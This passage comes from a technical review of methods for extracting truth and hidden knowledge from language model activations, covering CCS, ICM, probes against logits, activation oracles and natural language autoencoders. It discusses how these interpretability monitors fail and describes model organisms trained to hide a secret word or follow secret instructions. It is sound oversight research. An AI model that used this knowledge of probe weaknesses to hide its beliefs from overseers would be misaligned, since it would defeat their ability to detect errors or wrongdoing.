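Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the CCS loss perfectly. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, depending, for example, on whether the question has an even number of letters. Suppose that a probe outputs p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. The loss is then:

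(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0 = 0

The second term is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. A perfect truth detector could not achieve a lower loss than this letter counter.

Less confident probes have the same problem. As the table shows, swapping the two probabilities reverses an answer without changing the loss, so reversing any selection of a probe's answers also leaves the loss unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar result for a slightly corrected version of the loss.

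The proofs do not show that a linear probe could compute every such property from a model's activations, or that training would lead the probe to it. The property a probe learns depends on what stands out in the activations, so the team tested this with Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-weight model. The task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative.

They first added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, which is chance. PCA and a standard clustering method sorted the prompts by the added word instead. They ran CCS 50 times from different random starting weights, and in many runs it identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy.

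In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated whether she thought the review was positive. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only detect whether the last word of the prompt matches the word that follows "Alice thinks it is", rather than represent her opinion.

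That explanation does not work when Alice's opinion is only implied. In another experiment, the examples at the start of the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always giving a wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on the other topics. PCA and clustering mostly answered correctly, so this failure was less general.

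The result can also depend on ordinary choices of prompt wording. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, an instruction to interpret each question literally made the unsupervised methods more accurate on Chinchilla. If a probe had found the model's knowledge, such an instruction should not affect its accuracy. Researchers would need labels to find out which wording works best.

### Whether truth is one of a few candidates

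Burns anticipated part of this objection. A model might represent several truth-like features, including what is true and what a person would say is true. If there were only a few, researchers could find them all and then choose among them. Questions that people cannot answer might help, because a feature for human opinion should give no clear answer to them, while a feature for the model's own view might.

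Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model would represent only a few consistent sets of beliefs. A model can better predict internet text if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent.

Roger tested how many candidate directions UnifiedQA and GPT-J contain. After finding one CCS direction, Roger trained another probe constrained to be perpendicular to it, and repeated this 20 times. Accuracy fell only slightly, and in UnifiedQA the first two probes scored 92 and 91 percent. Combinations of these directions often worked too. Including or leaving out each of the 20 directions gives about a million (2²⁰) combinations, far more than a few candidates.

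But the angle between two probes can mislead here too. If true statements have the activation (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly, but removing the part of the activations along (1, 1) makes both useless. Roger likewise found that neither CCS nor a supervised probe did better than chance on the models' activations after removing the difference between the average true and false activations.

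Burns replied that 20 directions would be equivalent for practical purposes if they divided statements into roughly the same two groups. The directions found on Roger's datasets must mostly do so, because two probes with 92 and 91 percent accuracy can disagree on at most 17 percent of the questions. To settle the dispute, researchers would therefore need questions on which a probe for truth and probes for the other candidates would give different answers, rather than a count of directions. Farquhar's experiments show that a search without labels can find one of the other candidates on such questions.

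### Internal Coherence Maximization

The CCS loss compares only the two halves of each pair. Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, which Wen and colleagues developed at Anthropic, judges a whole set of labels at once. It uses a model's predictions and not its activations, so it is a way to elicit a concept, not to locate it. ICM scores a set of labels as follows:

score = α × P − I

To calculate P, the model gives a probability for each example's label after reading all the other examples with their labels. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is high when the model can predict each label from the others. I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between P and I.

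Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four statements. "Lying is more harmless than honesty" contradicts "Honesty is more harmless than lying", and there is a similar pair about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. With invented probabilities and α = 1, three ways of labelling them compare as follows:

| Statements labelled true | Probability of each label, given the others | P | I | Score |
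|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Lying and cheating are more harmless | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| All four | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

Giving every statement the same label makes the labels very easy to predict, and the penalty for contradictions is there to rule this out.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually. It starts with about eight randomly labelled examples, picks another example, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. It then fixes any contradictions, changing earlier labels if necessary. ICM keeps every change that raises the score. To help the search escape a poor start, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, but does so less often as the search goes on. Finally, the researchers train the model on the resulting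 labels.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and of Llama-3.1-70B on the other tasks, with CCS for comparison:

| Task | Trained on reference labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers to questions about misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
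| Identifying the male author of two | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

The reference labels are the correct answers except on Alpaca, where each label comes from one annotator. There, ICM's labels matched the majority view of four people better than the reference labels did.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They then used this reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. A different Anthropic reward model produced these scores, so they don't directly measure truth.

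ICM can only bring out a concept that is already salient, meaning prominent enough for the model to apply without being taught. To show this, the team imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked Llama which of two poems was better, without mentioning this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that fits this limit. They define coherence as the joint probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers, a quantity closely related to ICM's P. Preferring coherent answers amounts to preferring those that the pretrained model could describe most briefly. They prove that this gives the best worst-case guarantee among methods of the same type when the model closely approximates the process that produces the correct answers. The supervision still comes from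 everything the model learned in pretraining, so if the pretraining text contains a consistent and popular mistake, the most coherent labels may repeat it.

ICM's high score on TruthfulQA may be weaker evidence against this worry than it seems, because the test may have revealed some of the correct labels. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the consistency rule required two answers to the same question to share a label whenever their correct labels matched. If the model recognised one answer as obviously false, the rule could supply the right label for others that it was unsure about.

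Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods performed nearly as well as ICM. One, bootstrapping, puts a model's own answers into the next prompt as examples and repeats the process. On Alpaca, examples with random labels worked about as well as correctly labeled ones. They conclude that closing most of the gap on such datasets is not a demanding test.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM with Wen and colleagues' code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent. Without correct labels, a researcher would not know when to stop. One of Wen's co-authors had earlier replicated the findings on a different model with separate code, so the method can work, but it may be fragile.

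### Easy-to-hard generalisation and the stress tests

Another approach, easy-to-hard generalisation, uses labels, but only on questions that people can answer. Researchers train a model or a probe on these easy questions and hope that it also works on hard ones. The labels could keep it from learning distractions such as Alice's opinion, because they show which feature the researchers want. But the easy questions may share some other feature that the hard ones lack, and the model or probe may rely on that instead.

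Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests of both approaches were too easy, because truth was the most salient feature in the data, about half of the examples were true, and every question had an answer. They removed each of these advantages in turn and used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B to test CCS, PCA, bootstrapping and an easy-to-hard probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons. They did not test ICM itself or any other method that retrains the model.

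**Features more salient than truth.** The methods were tested on choosing between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. When the prompt added that a professor agreed with one of the two, chosen at random, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2.

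Natural data caused similar trouble. The team took statements by politicians and asked in the prompt whether each was factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. To remove such distractions, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the problems with the professor's opinion, but it did not appreciably improve the results.

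**Unbalanced data.** Someone looking for rare malicious code will have mostly harmless examples. In theory, this imbalance should be a serious problem for CCS. If every claim in the training data is false, every affirming version is false and every denying version is true, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference in truth along with the difference in wording.

The results only partly followed the theory. When all the GSM8K solutions were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than on balanced data, but when all the solutions were wrong, they did about as well or better. The methods did badly on sequences of computer commands, some of which installed malware. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-weight model had an AUROC above 0.75, at 0.87. The imbalance doesn't affect this probe because it never uses those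 examples. The same kind of probe reached only 0.67 on the 8-billion-weight model.

**Questions with no answer the model knows.** The team mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to the opinions. To check this, the team calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics:

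relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics) / Var(both together)

Relative confidence approaches 100 percent if the scores for opinions all stay in the middle, and it is 50 percent if the scores for opinions and mathematics have the same distribution. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but no method without labels for the hard questions reached a relative confidence of 60 percent. CCS tended to separate mathematics from politics instead of true from false. In a separate summary of the work, Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping ended up labelling every liberal opinion as correct.

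The team also tried two possible solutions, which they call hopes. One is to combine the approaches, for example by training a single probe to satisfy the CCS loss on hard questions and match the labels on easy ones. The unlabelled questions could show which features matter in the hard task, and the easy labels could rule out the wrong ones. The other is ensembling, which adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes in the hope that at least some of them track truth. This applies Burns's idea of several candidates. The two solutions can also be used together by giving more weight to probes that do well on the easy questions.

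Both approaches helped in some cases. On the politicians' statements, only ensembles of PCA directions followed the facts more than the politics. But they failed on a similar test with online comments, where the prompt asked about sexual content and the methods tended to detect general toxicity instead. No technique was reliable on all three challenges.

Some of the tests are artificial, especially the mixture of school mathematics and political opinion, and better methods may pass them. But Canavan and colleagues could measure the failures only because they had kept correct labels for testing. A developer using such a method to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways people cannot notice would have no correct labels, and might not discover that the method had failed until after the harm had occurred.

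## Whether a model's activations hold more than its answers reveal

Extracting truth from a model's activations is useful only if they contain something that its output does not. Many studies report that they do. *Revealing economic facts* (2025), for example, reports that a linear model trained on activations with a few dozen labelled examples often estimates economic statistics better than the language model's written answer. Researchers use the term "hidden knowledge" for knowledge that a probe can read from the activations but that the output does not show. How much they find depends on what they count as output, because the probabilities behind a written answer contain far more information than the answer itself.

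### Measuring knowledge by ranking answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, treat knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they collect plausible answers, score them all, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

K resembles AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question, so giving higher scores to answers to easier questions does not raise it. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

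The team used two main output scores. The first is the probability that the model would generate the answer. The second, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the token "True" when it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The team used a linear probe to get a score from the activations.

One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores:

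| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. Probability of generation ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8, or 0.375. P(True) ranks five pairs correctly (0.625), since a tie does not count as correct, and the probe ranks all eight correctly. K measures only the order of the answers, so the probe has a perfect K even though it gave its top answer less than a 50 percent chance of being correct.

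The full study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer by hand if it was missing. The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40 percent higher than that of the best output score, which was always P(True). The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama.

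On 9 percent of the questions, the correct answer never appeared in the 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer once the researchers added it. The share was 7.2 percent counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer less than a 1 percent chance. The models were right 21.2 percent of the time when they always took the most probable token. Using the probe to choose among the samples raised accuracy to 23.7 percent, and would have raised it to 32.0 percent if the samples had always included the correct answer.

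The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but a study can test only a few, and researchers can easily miscalculate those. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examines a software library that by default calculates P(True) at a position where the model usually writes something else. On MMLU, three Qwen3 models would usually have written an answer letter there, and the library's score was no better than chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A probe would beat that score even if the model fully expressed its knowledge elsewhere. There is no sign that Gekhman and colleagues made this mistake.

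### Error signals that depend on the skill

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's own free-form answer was wrong. They used ten datasets and four models from the Mistral and Llama families, with 7 or 8 billion weights. The probes worked best on activations at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct was 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the answer, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on logits. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe's lead over the logits was smaller (0.83 against 0.79).

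Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other datasets. Most scores were above chance, but they rarely beat the logits, which need no training. Most of what carried over was therefore probably the model's confidence, which is already visible in its output. Probes did transfer between some tasks that need the same skill, such as two tests of factual recall or two of common sense.

The team also sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. Accuracy rose on all three tasks they tried, in some cases by 30 to 40 points on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. A probe predicted whether a model would give many different answers to a question with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for predicting whether the model would keep repeating one wrong answer.

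### A model that always says yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a set of premises and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows, YES or NO. The 1,200 questions used 30 argument structures, each written in 20 subject areas. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the rest were made invalid by a single change, usually one that reversed the meaning, such as adding "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent.

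A linear probe on the same model distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on argument structures it had not seen in training. This looks like a clear case of hidden knowledge. But between the activations and the written answer there is another step, at which the model compares two logits:

margin = logit of YES − logit of NO

When the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. All the margins were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model would answer YES every time. But the margins tended to be higher for valid conclusions. When Villuri and colleagues used the margin as a score, it reached an AUROC of 0.887 without any training.

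Four invented margins show how a good ranking can produce useless answers, and what happens when the cut-off moves from 0 to 2.93, roughly the value that Villuri and colleagues found:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with a cut-off of 0 | Answer with a cut-off of 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.1 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.2 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.4 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 1.8 | YES | NO |

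The valid conclusion has the higher margin in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75 regardless of the cut-off. Accuracy rises from 50 to 75 percent.

The team chose the cut-off using 29 of the 30 argument structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Placing the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, but it relied on knowing that half of the conclusions were valid.

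Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to about 81 percent, in much the same way. The average margin moved to almost exactly zero, while the order of the margins stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.79). Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2 percent, which no cut-off could match, so the written reasoning probably added some computation.

The probe's advantage over the margin almost disappeared in larger models:

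| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-weight model gave worse written answers than the 4-billion-weight one because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO.

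Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompt and the answer labels for five models. Across 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the margins' AUROC changed much less. The base version of the smallest model also answered YES to almost everything, so the problem begins before chat training.

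A new cut-off does not fix every failure. When the 4-billion-weight model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt, which means the margin ranked the conclusions almost exactly backwards.

The probe's high score also partly reflects how plausible the conclusion sounds. A probe still reached 0.817 without the premises, because a false conclusion often sounds implausible by itself. When the false conclusion used the same words in swapped roles, the probe fell to 0.592 without the premises but still scored 0.915 with them. The activations therefore contain information about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, mixed with information about its plausibility.

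### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

By comparing the margin with the probe, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be no better than chance:

| Case | Margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A different cut-off |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing, as far as a linear probe can tell |

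On the logic questions, Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated, with a small concealed part. To check that their method does not find knowledge everywhere, the team built a second task. An ant moves on a grid, such as three units left and two up, and the model judges a statement about where the ant ends up. Each false statement gives the true end point of another ant's path, so the statement alone gives no clue to whether it is true. A probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.500.

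The model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost nothing to extract. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70.

The threshold explanation fits the shorter paths less well than the logic questions. On the shorter paths, the margin is about 0.09 above chance and the probe about 0.20, so more than half of what the probe detects is missing from the margin, and a better cut-off would recover little of it. Whether most hidden knowledge is already in the logits therefore depends on the task, even within this study.

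### Whether a threshold explains facts that a model cannot recall

A misplaced threshold cannot produce the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because K depends only on the order of the answers. A bias toward "True" that was equal for every candidate would leave the order and K unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues had also compared their probe with P(True), the nearest equivalent of the YES-NO margin, and the probe did better every time. For Llama, P(True) came close, which supports the idea that a good output score can account for much of an apparent gap.

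The two studies also test different abilities. Villuri and colleagues tested whether a model can judge an answer it is given. Their logic task has two possible answers, and the prompt contains everything the model needs to choose between them. In the other study, models sometimes failed to produce the correct answer in 1,000 samples. To name the maker of the Volvo B58, for example, a model has to retrieve the name from its weights, and changing one cut-off cannot make it write "Volvo Buses" instead of "BMW".

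Villuri and colleagues object to tests in which models write their own answers. When they asked small models to write conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the activations did. For the 4-billion-weight model under strict marking, the AUROC was 0.947 for the visible features and 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, an error visible in the text itself. The objection is weaker against Gekhman's study, where the candidate answers are short names and the probe has to rank several answers to one question.

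In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked facts through training in four families of open models and also found a gap between recognising a fact and recalling it. The models learned to verify a fact before they could generate it, and further training on other material damaged verification less than generation. After the researchers updated a fact, a model sometimes accepted both the old and the new answer as correct, so a model that recognises the right answer may still accept a wrong one.

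The gap also exists in leading models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests 2,150 facts with ten questions each and reports that such models encode most facts but cannot recall 25 to 33 percent of them without reasoning first. They encode rare facts almost as well as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts is often more than 25 points worse. On this view, a different prompt could elicit much of a model's hidden knowledge without access to its activations. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes testing for such knowledge by supplying only the first token of the right answer and checking whether the model can complete it. For comparison, the test also supplies wrong first tokens that are equally likely under the model.

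### Stronger comparisons with the output

The choice of output score can reverse the conclusion. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion weights. They used 50 labelled questions to compute a correctness direction, which is the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers. They used this direction to choose answers on three multiple-choice knowledge tests, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU.

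In all 36 combinations of model and test, the direction's accuracy was 3.4 to 26.0 points below the best score based on the model's choice of answer letter. But it was more accurate than cloze scoring, which uses the probability of the answer's full text, in 34 of the 36. A researcher who tried only cloze scoring would conclude that these models' activations hold more knowledge than their answers show.

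TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, was an exception. On it, the direction was more accurate than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, though the advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B. A direction computed from the answers without the questions kept 96 percent of the accuracy and also worked on separate true and false statements. Armstrong and colleagues therefore attribute most of the advantage to a truth signal in the answer text, like the one probes find in statements a model only reads. The outputs of larger models come to match this signal.

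The directions from the three knowledge tests were similar to one another but almost perpendicular to those from TruthfulQA. Like Orgad's results, this suggests that similar tasks share a correctness direction but different tasks may not.

Three further studies measured what activations add to information that is available without them:

- Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed 60.3 percent of the probe's signal, on average across 14 models. How much remained depended on the model's architecture and training.
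- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding activations to a combination of output signals raised the AUROC by between 0.0016 and 0.0596 in a Qwen and a Llama model. The smallest gains came on a task where the output signals were already nearly perfect.
- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that activations improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less over simple features of the prompt. They helped more in predicting whether a model would refuse or make something up. A refusal is the model's own decision, whereas correctness also depends on the world, which the model may not represent accurately.

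A comparison can also be unfair because the probe has learned from more examples than the model. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted requests into eight types in *Structured but Silent*, according to whether they need outside information, some processing of it, or an action such as a booking. Probes on four open models identified the type with 92.5 to 94.8 percent accuracy, while the models did much worse when asked to name it. But the probes had learned the researchers' categories from 1,600 labelled requests, and the models saw only four examples in the prompt. That difference may explain at least part of the gap.

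### Whether the signal belongs to the model

A probe can predict a model's mistakes just by recognising difficult questions. Any competent model's activations could provide that information, and it wouldn't show whether this particular model remembers the answer. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor et al., 2026) tested for this by predicting one model's correctness from another model's activations. The probes used activations from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, taken at the end of the question, before any answer.

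On the full test sets, other models' activations usually predicted whether a model's answers were correct about as well as its own activations did. Gemma was the only model whose own activations did slightly better on factual questions, and those activations also predicted the other models' mistakes well. The models were right and wrong on the same questions about 80 percent of the time for facts and 75 percent for mathematics, so a signal that predicts one model's success will usually predict another's. The similar results therefore may not mean that models lack private information about their own correctness.

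Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, each model's own activations now had an advantage on all three datasets, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This fits the idea that the activations reflect whether the model has found the fact in its own weights. A model's own activations had no such advantage in mathematics, perhaps because the difficulty lies in the problem and every model can represent it.

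The advantage on factual questions was small, closing about 5 percent of the distance between the other model's AUROC and a perfect 1. In a follow-up that included the larger Qwen-3-32B, Gemma's own activations gained 0.034 on TriviaQA, which closed 6.8 percent of the distance. Those figures imply AUROCs, averaged over the layers, of only about 0.53 for Gemma's own activations and 0.50 for the other model's. Qwen-3-32B showed a similar advantage on two of the three factual datasets. A model's activations seem to contain some information about its own memory, but on these questions it is too weak for a useful error detector.

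### Errors that resemble facts

Even a signal that recall succeeded does not show that the answer is true, because a model can recall a misleading association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago. In the paper's example, the association leads to a correct answer about where Obama studied and a wrong one about where he was born.

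They separated such errors from plain guesses in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B by blocking attention to the subject's name. If this changed the model's output more than it did on average for correct answers, they called the error associated. Otherwise, they called it unassociated. They then trained probes to tell each kind of error from correct answers:

| Score | Associated errors, AUROC | Unassociated errors, AUROC |
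|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token, Llama | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe at the last token, Mistral | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer, Llama | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The probes mostly detected whether the model was drawing on something it had learned about the subject. They still did better than the output probability on associated errors, so the activations were somewhat informative. The sorting rule also selects errors that resemble facts in that the model relies on the subject. However, when the team disturbed the activations at the subject and at the last token, associated errors again behaved like correct answers.

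Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. Among the most popular subjects, they made up 14 percent of Llama's answers and about 29 percent of its errors. Among the least popular, they made up about 1 percent of each. A detector tested mainly on obscure subjects could therefore look better than it would in ordinary use.

Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse questions it had answered wrongly. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82 percent of new questions with unassociated errors but only 28 percent of those with associated errors. It refused about the same share, 29.5 percent, of questions it had originally answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for questions with such errors to only 33 percent.

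*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B with more realistic statements. It replaced false statements, such as one about zebras that fly, with ones to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true versions. The best average accuracy for Llama fell only from 83 to 77 percent, so implausible wording did not fully explain the earlier success.

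The probes did much worse on answers the models wrote themselves. Servedio and colleagues asked each model the questions in a subset of TriviaQA ten times each, and kept those it answered correctly about half the time. Across the layers they tested, the probes' average accuracy was between 55 and 60 percent, where guessing would give about 50. A probe could not do well by recognising easy questions, because the same question had both right and wrong answers.

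That result seems to conflict with Orgad's, where a probe often picked the right answer from a model's several answers to one question. The position of the probe may explain part of the difference, since Servedio and colleagues probed the last token, while Orgad and colleagues probed the answer itself. Servedio's probes were also tested on questions from trivia websites that were absent from their training data. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) lends some support to Orgad's finding in a different kind of model. Early in a model's reasoning, its activations added little beyond question difficulty when predicting which questions it would get right, but they could still distinguish a right from a wrong attempt at the same question.

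## Turning activations into words, and asking the model about itself

A linear probe detects a single property, which the researcher has to choose before training it. If nobody suspects that a model tracks the user's gender, nobody will train a probe for it. Methods that describe activations in ordinary language avoid this problem. They are possible because every token enters a transformer as a list of numbers, and an activation is also a list of numbers, so a researcher can put an activation where a token would normally go and ask a language model to describe it.

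### Models that answer questions about activations

Language models are poor at answering questions about activations without training. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained one (the reader) to do it, an approach they called LatentQA. According to Barez and colleagues, each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. A commercial language model writes a prompt that fixes some property, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, along with a question about that property and the answer. The researchers give the prompt to the model they want to study (the target) and record its activations. The reader then learns to answer the question from the activations alone.

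Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used more varied training data to produce readers that could answer a much wider range of questions. They trained one for each of four models: Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each oracle is a further-trained copy of its target. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one of the target's activations, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, at each placeholder:

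h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding the two, so that activations from different layers have a similar effect. For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a v of (0, 20) shrinks to (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9).

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind came from LatentQA, and the second were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. Examples of this third kind need no labels, so researchers can make them from any text.

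Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on model organisms, which are models trained to show a known behaviour. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original Gemma, but it named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On a version of Llama that followed secret instructions, the lead was smaller (59 against 52 percent). On two of three tasks, the oracles also did at least as well as the best method that needs no access to activations, such as having the model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is".

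*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that oracles are hard to evaluate because they could answer many questions just by reconstructing the text that the target was reading. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave them a prompt that contained only a person's name. The models themselves answered more than 80 percent of open-ended questions about these people. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food or country, the oracles for the open models were right about 14 percent of the time, against 5 percent for untrained readers. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 percent. The oracles can therefore read some facts that are only in a model's weights, but they miss most of them.

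The oracles often guess wrongly, and they aren't trained to express uncertainty. A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model's activation encodes that the user is Russian might output "yes" because the idea is plausible, without finding evidence for it in the activation.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a reader that needs neither a question nor a correct answer. The team, at Anthropic, trains two copies of the target model together:

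1. Run the target on a text and record its activation h at one token, in a middle or late layer.
2. Give h to the first copy, the verbalizer, which writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only this description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which produces an activation ĥ.
4. Calculate the squared distance between h and ĥ.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to make the distance smaller, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small distances.

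This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the reconstruction improved while the text turned into gibberish. So the team first trains both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each token. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing readable.

The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) / (average squared distance between h and the mean activation)

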